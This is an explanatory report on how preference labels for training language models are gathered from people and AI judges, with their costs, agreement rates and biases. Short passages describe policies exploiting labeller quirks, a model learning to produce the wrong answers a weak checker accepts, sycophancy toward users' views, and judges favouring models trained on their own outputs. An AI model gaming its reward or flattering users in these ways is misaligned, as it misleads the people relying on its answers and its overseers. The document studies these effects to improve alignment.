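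| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Training an annotator | A tutorial and 10 practice items |
| Comparing responses in a short conversation | 57 seconds |
| Comparing two long responses about a document | 419 seconds |
| Also marking good and bad passages, with reasons | 36 seconds more |
| Explaining a finished judgement aloud | 4.6 to 5.1 minutes more |
| Quality control in HelpSteer2 | At least two further human reviews |

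Annotators spend most of their time on long responses reading them, so marking passages adds only 9% to the labeling time. The marks also make the label more useful. CH-Wang and colleagues had a model rewrite the passages that annotators disliked, and used the successive versions as preference pairs. Based on human ratings, a policy trained on these pairs would be expected to beat one trained on the same number of ordinary comparisons about 71% of the time. The ratings came from only 263 comparisons among seven models, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

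HelpSteer3 keeps three judgements per pair, or about 121,000 in total. At one minute each they would take 2,000 hours, and at seven minutes 14,000 hours, not counting reviews or discarded work. The higher figure is probably closer, given how much annotators had to write. Even a much smaller project can be slow. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, fewer than 20 annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months.

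### How often annotators agree

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, which had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time, so 72.6% is about 45% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The measures below all put chance at 0 and perfect agreement at 1, but they are only roughly comparable because the weighted ones penalise large disagreements more than small ones.

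| Labels | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training labellers | Converted from 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Long responses about documents | Fleiss' kappa | 0.47 |
| Short chats, crowd workers | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.25 |
| MultiPref | Weighted kappa | 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2, before filtering | Weighted kappa | 0.39 |
| HelpSteer3, after filtering | Weighted kappa | 0.89 |

The crowd-worker figure comes from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), in which de Langis, Walker and colleagues collected new labels for 1,000 pairs from an Anthropic dataset. The new labels matched the originals only 59% of the time. The figures for unfiltered HelpSteer2 and for MultiPref, another public preference dataset, come from *Diverging Preferences* (2024).

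HelpSteer3 calculated its much higher figure after removing outlying scores and contested pairs, so the figure does not mean that its annotators agreed twice as much as everyone else. This kind of selection can produce agreement even among people who are guessing. If five people each guess between two options, at least three must give the same answer, so keeping the three closest answers would show perfect agreement. HelpSteer3's six-point scale weakens this effect but does not remove it.

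In HelpSteer2, annotators' agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team clarified its instructions, reviewed the work and kept only the three closest scores. Dropping the most contested pairs raised it to 0.791. Clearer instructions probably helped, but the figures do not separate their effect from the effect of discarding the scores and pairs with the most disagreement.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested preference labels in HelpSteer3 by withholding one annotator's vote and checking whether it matched the direction the others agreed on. Strong preferences matched 3.65 percentage points more often than weak ones, so a "much better" label deserves only a little more trust than a "slightly better" one.

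### What voting can and cannot fix

If each annotator is right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p).$$

The first term is the probability that all three annotators are right, and the second is the probability that exactly two are. With $p=0.75$, each term is about 0.42, so the majority is right 84% of the time. With five annotators, the majority would be right 90% of the time.

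OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labellers 77%. The formula predicts 81% for the majority, but it assumes that the researchers are always right, and they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. If researchers were instead right 84% of the time and labellers 82%, with independent errors, a labeller would agree with a researcher 72% of the time and with another labeller 70%, and a majority of three would agree with a researcher 78% of the time. The corresponding observed figures were 72%, 72% and 77%. Random error is therefore enough to explain them, although they come from different subsets of the data, so the close fit may be partly luck.

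This calculation cannot detect mistakes that labellers and researchers tend to share, because they look like agreement. Suppose one pair in five contains a polished but wrong response that misleads most people, and labellers are right on 35% of these pairs and 85% of the others. Their average accuracy is still 75%.

| Annotators voting | Right, independent errors | Right, with misleading pairs | Right on the misleading pairs alone |
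|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 35% |
| 3 | 84% | 81% | 28% |
| 5 | 90% | 83% | 24% |
| 101 | Nearly 100% | 80% | Under 1% |

Majority voting among annotators makes labels worse on response pairs that mislead most of them, because it amplifies the majority's view. The resulting errors are consistent, which makes them harder to find than scattered ones.

Majority voting can also mislead when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers to some kind of question and 40% prefer thorough ones. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on individual votes learns a gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.41$ in favour of short answers, which reflects the split. A panel of 101 people would choose the short answer by majority vote 98% of the time. The same reward model trained on the panel's decisions would learn a gap of about 3.9, as if almost everyone preferred short answers.

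### Faults that annotators share

Annotators may prefer longer responses. In NVIDIA's original HelpSteer data, ratings for length and helpfulness correlated at 0.26, and in HelpSteer2 this fell to 0.06. Wang, Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that length influenced annotators less. But the correlation doesn't necessarily show bias, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. The newer responses were also three times as long on average and came from stronger models, so the drop may not be due to the annotators.

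Annotation instructions are partly responsible for the preference for formatting. HelpSteer3's guidelines tell annotators to choose "much better" when responses differ greatly in readability and formatting. A policy that learns to use headings and lists everywhere may therefore be overapplying a preference that came from the developer's instructions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* informally reports that reward models trained on conflicting preferences tended to pick up surface features such as text format. This is plausible, because formatting is one of the few things left to learn when judgements about content cancel out.

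*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that annotators were less likely to report factual errors in responses with an assertive tone. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that responses in existing preference data were more likely to be preferred if they matched the user's views. HelpSteer3's guidelines try to counter this by telling annotators to prefer a response that corrects a false premise, but this only works if the annotator recognises that the premise is false.

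Annotators often can't check expert work. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used reference labels from people who could consult search engines and language models. People who relabelled the pairs without language models matched the reference on 81% of objective questions and 76% of subjective ones. Some mismatches may be errors in the reference labels, but the small difference suggests that questions with factual answers are little easier to judge if the annotator can't find the answer. The team also found prompts that only a specialist could judge.

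Some annotators do not read far enough to see a mistake. De Langis and colleagues blurred the text so that people had to move a mouse over it to read it, and recorded what they uncovered. Annotators often skipped the end of a response, especially the one they rejected. Those who disagreed had read about as much of the text as those who agreed, so skimming did not show up as disagreement. If three people all stop before an error in the last paragraph, a vote will not reveal it. The interface may have encouraged skimming, since some participants complained that it slowed them down.

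*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (OpenAI, 2019) warned against testing a policy with the same workforce that supplied its training labels. Training rewards the policy for exploiting quirks in how those people label, and they are unlikely to notice.

### Error and legitimate disagreement

In MultiPref, four people judged each pair of responses. They disagreed over which response was better in about 39% of pairs, even after *Diverging Preferences* set aside cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. Some of them must have missed something, while others wanted a different kind of answer.

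Discussion can help distinguish oversights from real differences in preference. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Most of their disagreements were therefore probably oversights, though some researchers may have given way to a persuasive colleague. They also shared a goal, whereas two annotators who want different things from a chatbot could still disagree after a long discussion.

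Another test is whether a person's judgements are consistent, since tastes should persist from one occasion to the next and random slips should not. In a study by He and colleagues, language models saw examples of one annotator's past judgements and predicted new ones. In the best setting, accuracy was 9.9 points higher than without examples. Some of this gain may come from seeing worked examples of any kind, but the study also found a stable personal habit that changes the labels without being a mistake or a moral view. People who often called ties when judging helpfulness also did so when judging harmlessness, with a correlation of 0.73, although only ten people did both tasks.

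Preference labels also depend on how the question is asked. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites evidence that preferences inferred from ratings often conflict with those from rankings, for both people and models. The choice of contractor may also affect the labels. HelpSteer3's annotators from Scale AI mostly gave clear preferences, while those from Translated hedged more often. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the contractors trained annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality.

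NVIDIA's team says that a large disagreement may mean the task was too subjective or that someone missed an important point, but its filters drop the pair either way. Removing annotators who often disagree with others has the same weakness, because it excludes careful people with minority tastes along with careless ones. A developer who wants a reward model to represent divided opinion has to keep the individual votes.

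### Who supplies the labels in 2026

OpenAI hired InstructGPT's contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It screened them for ability to spot harmful outputs and sensitivity to the preferences of different groups, but did not require professional qualifications. In 2024, the HelpSteer2 team removed coding prompts because its annotators lacked the expertise to judge them. A year later, HelpSteer3 used people with software engineering experience for code and people with relevant degrees for science.

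Mercor, founded in 2023 as a recruitment business, now finds specialists to train and test AI models. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

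Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, who include lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Those payments would total around $410 million in six months, enough for about four million hours of work at $100 an hour. By contrast, de Langis and colleagues paid crowd workers $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons. The workers' reading speeds imply that this was at most about $10 an hour.

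Higher hourly rates help explain why spending on human feedback has risen even though AI labels are cheap. Suppose a developer buys 100,000 one-minute comparisons from general raters at $10 an hour, for about $17,000. It then gives this work to a model and buys 10,000 harder comparisons from specialists, who take seven minutes on each and charge $100 an hour. The developer now spends about $117,000 on human labels and gets a tenth as many. Specialists can also write criteria that a model judge applies to many responses, so an hour of their work can affect far more training than a single comparison would.

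Some companies have a legal reason to pay people for labels. Wang, Dong and colleagues point out that several AI providers forbid customers to use model outputs to develop competing models. These bans do not explain spending by OpenAI or Anthropic, which can use their own models as labellers. Wang, Zeng and colleagues argue that if companies with the strongest models still hire specialists, human labels must remain valuable. The hiring shows that these companies expect a benefit, but it does not show how large the benefit is or whether it comes from preference labels. Mercor also sells evaluations, so its revenue does not measure spending on RLHF alone.

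In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Mercor's chief executive, Foody, announced $750 million of new investment at a valuation of $20 billion and argued that demand for specialist knowledge grows as models improve. Foody has an obvious interest in that forecast. Mercor is also preparing for other kinds of training. According to 茄子, it announced in July 2026 that it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that designs simulated software environments where models can learn by completing tasks, with less need for human judgements.

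## Preference labels from AI models

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model, instead of a human annotator, reads a prompt and two responses and chooses the better one.

### From a prompt to a label

In experiments at Google, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used the following labelling procedure, described in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. The prompt to the model judge contained, in order, instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the text in question, two candidate responses, and a closing phrase such as "Preferred Response=". The judge's next token should be "1" or "2". The researchers took the probability of each and rescaled the two to add up to 1. If "1" has a probability of 0.48 and "2" has 0.12, the first response gets a label of 0.8.

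Many judges favour a response because of its position. The team ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results to cancel this bias. Suppose a judge would prefer response A with a probability of 0.62 on its merits, but strongly favours whichever response comes first. It might give A 0.92 when A comes first and 0.18 when A comes second. The average is 0.55, which still favours A but understates the preference. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover roughly 0.62, provided that position shifts them equally in both directions.

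The result is a soft label, which keeps the judge's uncertainty. If $p$ is the label for the first response and $\Delta$ is the gap between the reward model's two scores, the loss is

$$-\,p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)=p$, so the best gap $\Delta$ is about 0.2 for a label of 0.55 and 2.2 for a label of 0.9. Hard labeling rounds both labels to 1, so a larger gap always lowers the loss.

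Lee and colleagues also had the judge write out its reasoning before they read the probabilities. Combined with detailed instructions, this raised its agreement with human labels on summaries from 76.1% to 78.0%. Worked examples in the prompt helped only when the task was to judge harmlessness. The size of the judge, a PaLM 2 model, mattered more, and the smallest version agreed with human labels only 62.7% of the time. They note that people agreed with one another on 73% to 77% of these comparisons. This comparison favors the judge, because its test set included only pairs on which the human annotator had been confident.

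A developer can train a reward model on these labels, or have the judge score the policy's responses directly during training. For direct scoring, Lee and colleagues asked the judge for a rating from 1 to 10, then averaged the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. Human raters preferred the directly scored policy's summaries to those of a policy trained with a reward model 60% of the time, or 56% after a correction for length. Both policies were trained with a small model as the judge. One likely reason for the difference is that the reward model was trained on the starting policy's responses and became less reliable as the policy changed.

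Direct scoring can need many more calls to the judge than labelling pairs. Labelling all 92,000 pairs in the summary dataset in both orders takes 184,000 calls. Scoring just one response per post in each of eight passes through the roughly 117,000 training posts takes about 935,000.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced RLAIF in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm, so they wrote a short list of principles called a constitution. A model trained only to be helpful answered provocative prompts, criticised each answer according to a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers.

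For reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each prompt, and another model chose the less harmful one using one of 16 principles, picked at random. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The original RLAIF system trained a single reward model on the resulting 182,831 AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

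Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. When the judge reasoned before labeling, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6 gave the best results. With this limit, the reward difference that minimizes the loss for a pair of responses is at most 0.41.

Crowdworkers found the resulting policy less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the test favoured the AI labels, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer responses that explained an objection over evasive ones. The human harmlessness labels came from an earlier project without that instruction, and Bai and colleagues think those labels probably rewarded evasion. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better instructions rather than a better labeller.

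Labelling instructions are much easier to change with AI labels than with human labels. Some overtrained policies added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to hostile prompts. The team rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction, and behaviour seemed to improve. With human labels, the same change would have required collecting a new dataset.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). It replaces the list of separate principles with a long explanation of the values the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic says the document plays "an even more central role in training" than before. Claude uses it to write synthetic training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic does not say in the announcement how these rankings enter training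 or what share of its preference labels still comes from people.

### AI labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues compared AI labels with human ones in 2023, using a small PaLM 2 policy and a much larger PaLM 2 judge. Human raters compared the trained policies with each other and with the supervised model that training started from. The corrected figures estimate what the win rates would have been if the responses had been equally long.

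| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, length corrected | Helpful dialogue | Dialogue, length corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against supervised model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against supervised model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

AI and human labels were about equally useful on both tasks, though for summaries more than half of the apparent improvement over the supervised model was associated with longer summaries. On a separate harmlessness task, raters judged 88% of the RLAIF policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the supervised model. This result is better evidence for AI harmlessness labels than Anthropic's test, because raters marked each response harmful or harmless and had no reason to penalise evasion.

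The team estimated that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper than human ones. At 2023 prices, labelling a pair of summaries in both orders with GPT-4 would have cost about 6 cents. Human annotation cost about 11 cents per 50 words, so a human label cost ten times as much once the task reached about 270 words. Adding AI labels to the human ones did not improve the results. The policy trained on both beat the supervised model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained on human labels alone, and the two policies tied when compared directly.

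A reward model's agreement with people poorly predicted the quality of the policy trained with it. Reward models trained on human labels predicted held-out human choices better than those trained on AI labels on all three tasks (79.3% against 74.2% on summaries), yet their policies did no better. Of two AI labelling prompts, the one whose labels agreed more with people led to the better policy, even though its reward model agreed with people less often (74.2% against 77.9%).

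### Biases in a judge's labels

Position bias is the easiest to measure. When Lee and colleagues reversed the order of the two responses, their largest judge chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and their smallest did so in 56%. In those pairs, the largest judge nearly always favoured the first position, and the two smaller judges nearly always favoured the second, so a developer can't assume which position a new judge will favour. These rates are for outdated models, but researchers at Meta still scored pairs in both orders in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026).

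That report also gives recent evidence of how length affects a judge. The team trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on chat prompts, and GPT-4o judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests. When the model reasoned before answering, training raised its win rate by 10.0 points, or 6.4 after a correction for length. Without that reasoning, the gain was 13.7 points before the correction and 13.6 after. The correction thus removed about a third of the gain in the first setting and almost none in the second, though some of what it removed may have been real improvement.

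Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own responses. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared model rankings on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an early GPT-4 model was the judge, with rankings on LMArena, which are based on human votes. The GPT-4 model ranked one place higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than on LMArena. This is consistent with self-preference, but a difference of one place for one model is weak evidence.

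The team mainly studied a less obvious bias, which they call preference leakage, in which a judge favours models trained on its own outputs or those of a related model. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer 30,000 prompts, trained a copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, and had both teachers judge the copies against each other. The leakage score is the amount by which a copy's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two judges, divided by that average. If the copies are equally good, a score of 23.6% means that each judge picks the copy trained on its answers about 62% of the time.

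| How the judge is related to the student | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge wrote the student's training answers | 23.6% |
| Judge's student wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Closely related model from the same company wrote them | 8.9% |
| More distant model from the same company wrote them | 2.8% |
| Student learned from the judge's preference labels instead | 5.2% |

Preference labels leaked much less than written answers did. This is reassuring for RLAIF, but a developer should still test an RLAIF policy with an unrelated judge.

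The score was close to zero when the team paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3, and high in both pairs that included Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, so that each favours both students and the score does not reflect this bias. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a judge is fair.

Much of the bias appears to come from style and formatting. Leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the responses to remove stylistic habits, and to 9.8% when formatting was removed. The judges couldn't reliably tell which responses came from their own students, but a small classifier trained to identify the source was right 82% of the time.

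On human-labelled pairs, GPT-4 wrongly favoured its students more often than it wrongly favoured their rivals, by 17.8 percentage points. Unsurprisingly, a warning in the prompt did not help, leaving the gap at 18.3 points. Having the judge reason first reduced it to 15.6, and adjusting the scores with a held-out set of examples reduced it most, to 7.3.

### Why more labels do not help

More labels from a biased AI judge make the reward model better at reproducing the judge's bias. Suppose the judge picks the response with more headings 60% of the time when two responses are equally good. With 100 such pairs, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the preference is hard to distinguish from chance. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.5 points, and a reward model can reliably learn to add 0.41 to the reward of the response with more headings.

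Reinforcement learning then magnifies the bias, as it did the quirk in the earlier fixed-PRM example. With $\beta=0.1$, a policy that initially used the headings in half its responses would end up using them in 98%.

Position bias is easier to remove than biases about headings and length, because the developer decides which response comes first. Random ordering turns position bias into noise that averages out over many labels, and judging each pair in both orders removes it sooner. Reordering does not remove biases about headings and length, because those features are part of the response. Neither does asking the same judge again. When Lee and colleagues sampled several lines of reasoning from their judge and averaged the labels, agreement with people fell. A judge from another company can help, but only with biases that the two judges do not share.

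An AI judge that is usually right can still make a model worse if its errors are consistent. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems with complicated mathematical answers. They used different models to check its answers against the known ones. One small checker agreed with people on 83% of 168 difficult cases, but training with it lowered the model's average score from 13.3% to 9.5%. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people on 95% of the cases, and training with it raised the score to 31.8%. Of the answers that the small checker accepted in the 168 cases, 17% were wrong, compared with 3% for GPT-OSS-120B. The trained model probably learned to produce the kinds of wrong answer that the small checker accepted.

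### Training a judge on the policy's own outputs

Aggarwal and colleagues also trained a judge specifically for the policy it would score, using a method called RLLM (reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model). They sampled 16 responses to each mathematics problem from the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, and had GPT-OSS-120B mark each response right or wrong. They then used GRPO to train the judge, Qwen3-32B, on 18,774 examples to reason about a response and predict its mark, with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. After this training, the judge's scores served as the policy's reward.

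The policy trained on 3,000 problems whose answers a simple rule could not check. The judges in this table did not see the known answers during policy training.

| Source of reward | Five mathematics competitions | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| AceMath-7B, a conventional reward model | 36.1% | 16.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 35.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 38.8% | 17.8% |
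| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 41.3% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 41.9% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | 43.4% | 18.8% |

The trained judge produced a better policy than GPT-OSS-120B, the larger model that had supplied its training labels. GPT-OSS-120B may have had the known answers when it produced those labels, which would have made them better than its unaided scores. The trained judge's advantage over the untrained Qwen3-32B is less certain than it appears from the averages, because 1.3 points of the 1.5-point difference in mathematics come from a single competition, though physics scores also improved.

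Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* reports two conditions for training a language model to judge a policy's responses. The judge must be trained on responses from the policy it will score. Judges trained on responses from a Llama model or a larger Qwen model improved on tests of similar responses but did not produce better policies. The judge must also be stronger than the policy. Training raised the 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy by 10 points but did not improve a judge the same size as the policy.

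The method needs a lot of computation for such a small policy. Aggarwal and colleagues used 128 H200 chips to train the judge and 64 to train the policy. For chat, they had the judge compare pairs of responses, which adds to the computation. With eight responses per prompt, comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 judgements. Comparing one randomly chosen response with the other seven, also in both orders, takes 14. More comparisons helped on hard chat prompts but made little difference elsewhere.

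### Learning from a judge's choices or its answers

A developer who has a strong model to use as a judge could also have it write answers for the policy to imitate. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that most of RLAIF's apparent success comes from using a weaker model to write the answers for supervised training than to label preferences. In popular recipes of the time, GPT-3.5 wrote the answers and the stronger GPT-4 supplied the labels. Improvement in the reinforcement learning stage could therefore come from switching to a better model, with no special benefit from reinforcement learning itself.

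To test this, they trained several base models on the same prompts. The RLAIF versions imitated GPT-3.5's answers on 10% of the prompts, then learned from GPT-4's preferences on the rest. Their win rates were usually at least 10 percentage points higher than those of versions that only imitated GPT-3.5. But versions that imitated GPT-4's answers on all the prompts did as well as RLAIF or better, and adding GPT-4's preference labels to that training helped little. This is plausible, because a hard preference label carries at most one bit of information, while a written answer gives the policy a target at every token. Labels also don't necessarily take less compute to produce, since the model has to read two responses first.

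However, the evaluation probably favoured imitation, because GPT-4 judged the final comparisons and the imitation models had been trained on GPT-4's outputs. Li and colleagues found that preference leakage, a judge's bias towards models trained on its own data, was more than four times as large for imitation as for preference labels. Sharma and colleagues also ran the comparison with Claude as both teacher and judge, which has the same problem.

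Later results show that the judge does not always have to be a stronger model. In the table above, Qwen3-1.7B improved by 3.6 points in mathematics when it served as its own judge. Preference leakage can't explain this, because the tests had known answers. The judge did have an advantage, because it reasoned before scoring while the policy trained without long reasoning. Lee and colleagues had already found something similar for helpful dialogue. They trained a policy on scores from its own starting model, and human raters preferred the trained policy to the starting model 66% of the time.

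So the objection does not hold as a general account of RLAIF, though it may still hold for the larger gains. The trained 32-billion-parameter judge added another 4.6 points, but Aggarwal and colleagues did not test whether the policy learned more from the judge's scores than it could have from fine-tuning on the judge's own solutions.

### Reward models without preference labels

Some researchers use no labeller. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) split mathematical web pages into openings and continuations. They trained a reward model to score each opening's real continuation above the other continuations in the same batch. A batch of 32 yields 992 comparisons, and the usual Bradley-Terry loss applies.

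The wrong continuations have to be hard to spot. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose by up to 7.7 points when cuts could fall in the middle of a sentence, but by only 0.8 when they had to fall between sentences. With cuts allowed anywhere, neighbouring passages from the same page stayed in the same batch, so the topic alone could not identify the right continuation. The team also penalised very high and very low scores. Without this penalty, choosing the top-scoring answer from a large set gave worse results than choosing at random.

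The gains are over a model with an untrained scoring layer, which is a weak baseline. Final scores on RewardBench 2 ranged from 33.2 to 57.0. The reward models were more useful in mathematics, where they matched or beat conventional ones of similar size at selecting answers and training policies. A real continuation usually follows logically from its opening, which matters in a proof. It is less clear why this would teach a reward model to pick the kinder or more honest of two coherent replies, although scores on safety questions also rose.

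A similar approach works for video. *IsoVRBench* (2026) describes a reward model trained on 160,000 pairs labelled through controlled interventions. It scored 60.1 on one benchmark, compared with 56.3 for a model of the same size and design trained on human preferences. On three other benchmarks, it trailed that model by 1.7 to 5.2 points. The benchmark where it led included two video generators missing from the human-labelled training data. The human-trained model underrated both and overrated the two it had seen.

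Researchers who train a reward model without a labeller still have to decide what counts as better. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained a model to score image captions from the web above altered versions of the same captions. Two versions of the model, trained on different halves of the alterations, tied on the main benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations. The choice of alterations determined which errors each version learned to penalise, much as written instructions do for an annotator.

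## Dividing a labelling budget between people and models

Human preference labels cost at least 100 times as much as AI ones. Lambert puts 2026 prices at $1 or more for a human label, sometimes above $10, and less than $0.01 for an AI label. The gap was smaller in 2023, when *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* gave about $0.05 for an AI label and $0.75 for three minutes of a person's time.

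Labelling costs vary a lot between projects. *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates $0.10 to $0.70 per human label, though some of the project's researchers labelled pairs unpaid. Lambert's price for AI labels is based on GPT-4o, and a judge that reasons at length or searches the web costs more.

Against this saving stands the trade-off in Lambert's rule of thumb: AI labels have less noise but more bias.

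### What $10,000 buys

Suppose a developer has $10,000 to find out which of two response styles people prefer. Human labels cost $1 each and AI labels cost $0.01 each, so the budget covers 10,000 human labels or 1,000,000 AI labels. People prefer the first style 55% of the time, but the AI judge chooses it only 48% of the time.

| | 10,000 human labels | 1,000,000 AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share for the first style | 55% | 48% |
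| Standard error | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |
| Range of 95% of results | 54.0% to 56.0% | 47.9% to 48.1% |
| Apparent winner | First style | Second style |

The AI estimate is ten times as precise, but it puts the wrong style ahead. Fifty human labels would have a standard error of 7 points, equal to the judge's bias, so for this question they would be about as accurate as the million AI labels. With 51 human labels, the majority would favour the right style about 76% of the time.

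Noise does less damage. If careless annotators flip 30% of the human labels at random, the first style's share drops from 55% to 52%. That is still a majority, but its lead over an even split falls from 5 points to 2, so the developer needs about six times as many labels to detect the preference as clearly. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) tested this by flipping labels in several preference datasets, and found reward models fairly robust. On UltraFeedback, which has AI labels, flipping 30% of them made the reward model less overconfident. Its calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

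Human labels have biases too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that these labels may also shift with the rater's state, for example if tired annotators tended to pick the shorter response. This is still a hypothesis, and it is hard to test because most available datasets record only the prompt, the responses and the choice.

### Correcting the AI average with a human sample

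The developer can also combine the two sources. People label a random sample of the pairs, and the judge labels the same sample and many more pairs. The combined estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\bar h+\lambda\,(\bar a_{\text{all}}-\bar a_{\text{sample}})$$

where $\bar h$ is the share of human labels that favour the first style, $\bar a_{\text{sample}}$ is the judge's share on the same pairs, and $\bar a_{\text{all}}$ is its share on the large set. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the AI labels count.

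Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 pairs, people choose the first style 56% of the time and the judge chooses it 49% of the time. On the large set, the judge chooses it 48% of the time, so the sample seems to favour the first style by about a point more than the large set does. The simple correction, with $\lambda=1$, estimates people's share on the large set as 56 + (48 − 49) = 55%. The judge's bias cancels on average because it affects the judge's shares on both sets equally.

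Removing the bias does not make the estimate precise. If $h$ and $a$ are the person's and the judge's labels for one pair (1 for the first style, 0 for the second), and the judge has labelled a very large set, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(h-\lambda a)}{n}$$

for a human sample of size $n$. Human labels alone have a variance of 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 per label. If the judge and the person disagree on 25% of pairs, simple correction gives 0.25 − 0.07² = 0.2451, where 0.07 is the judge's bias. A million AI labels have reduced the variance by 1%. Simple correction removes the variation that people and the judge share, but adds the judge's own errors, and in this case the two effects almost cancel.

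Giving the AI labels less weight works better. The best weight is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,a)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}=\frac{0.126}{0.2496}\approx0.50,$$

which cuts the variance by the squared correlation between $h$ and $a$, here 26%. This is worth as much as 35% more human labels. The table keeps the averages at 55% and 48% and varies how often the judge agrees with people on individual pairs.

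| Agreement with people | Variance, simple correction | Variance, best weight | Value of 1,000 human labels with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% lower | 65% lower | 2,890 |
| 75% | 1% lower | 26% lower | 1,350 |
| 65% | 39% higher | 9% lower | 1,100 |
| 50% | 100% higher | Unchanged | 1,000 |

The value of AI labels therefore depends on how often they agree with people. Beyond a certain point their number hardly matters, and they are so cheap that a few hundred dollars buys nearly all the useful ones. With 75% agreement, the best split of the $10,000 is about $9,500 for people and $500 for the judge, which gives the precision of about 12,000 human labels. With 90% agreement, the best split is about $8,800 for people and $1,200 for the judge, which gives the precision of about 22,000 human labels.

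Agreement of 90% may be out of reach for individual votes, because people agree with one another on only about three-quarters of such comparisons. At that level the possible gain is modest, and Lee and colleagues found no gain when they added AI labels to human ones.

### Correcting the labels that train a policy

A reward model has to learn far more than one average. The developer can apply the same correction to each pair, replacing its label with

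$$\tilde p=a+\frac{z}{q}\,(h-a)$$

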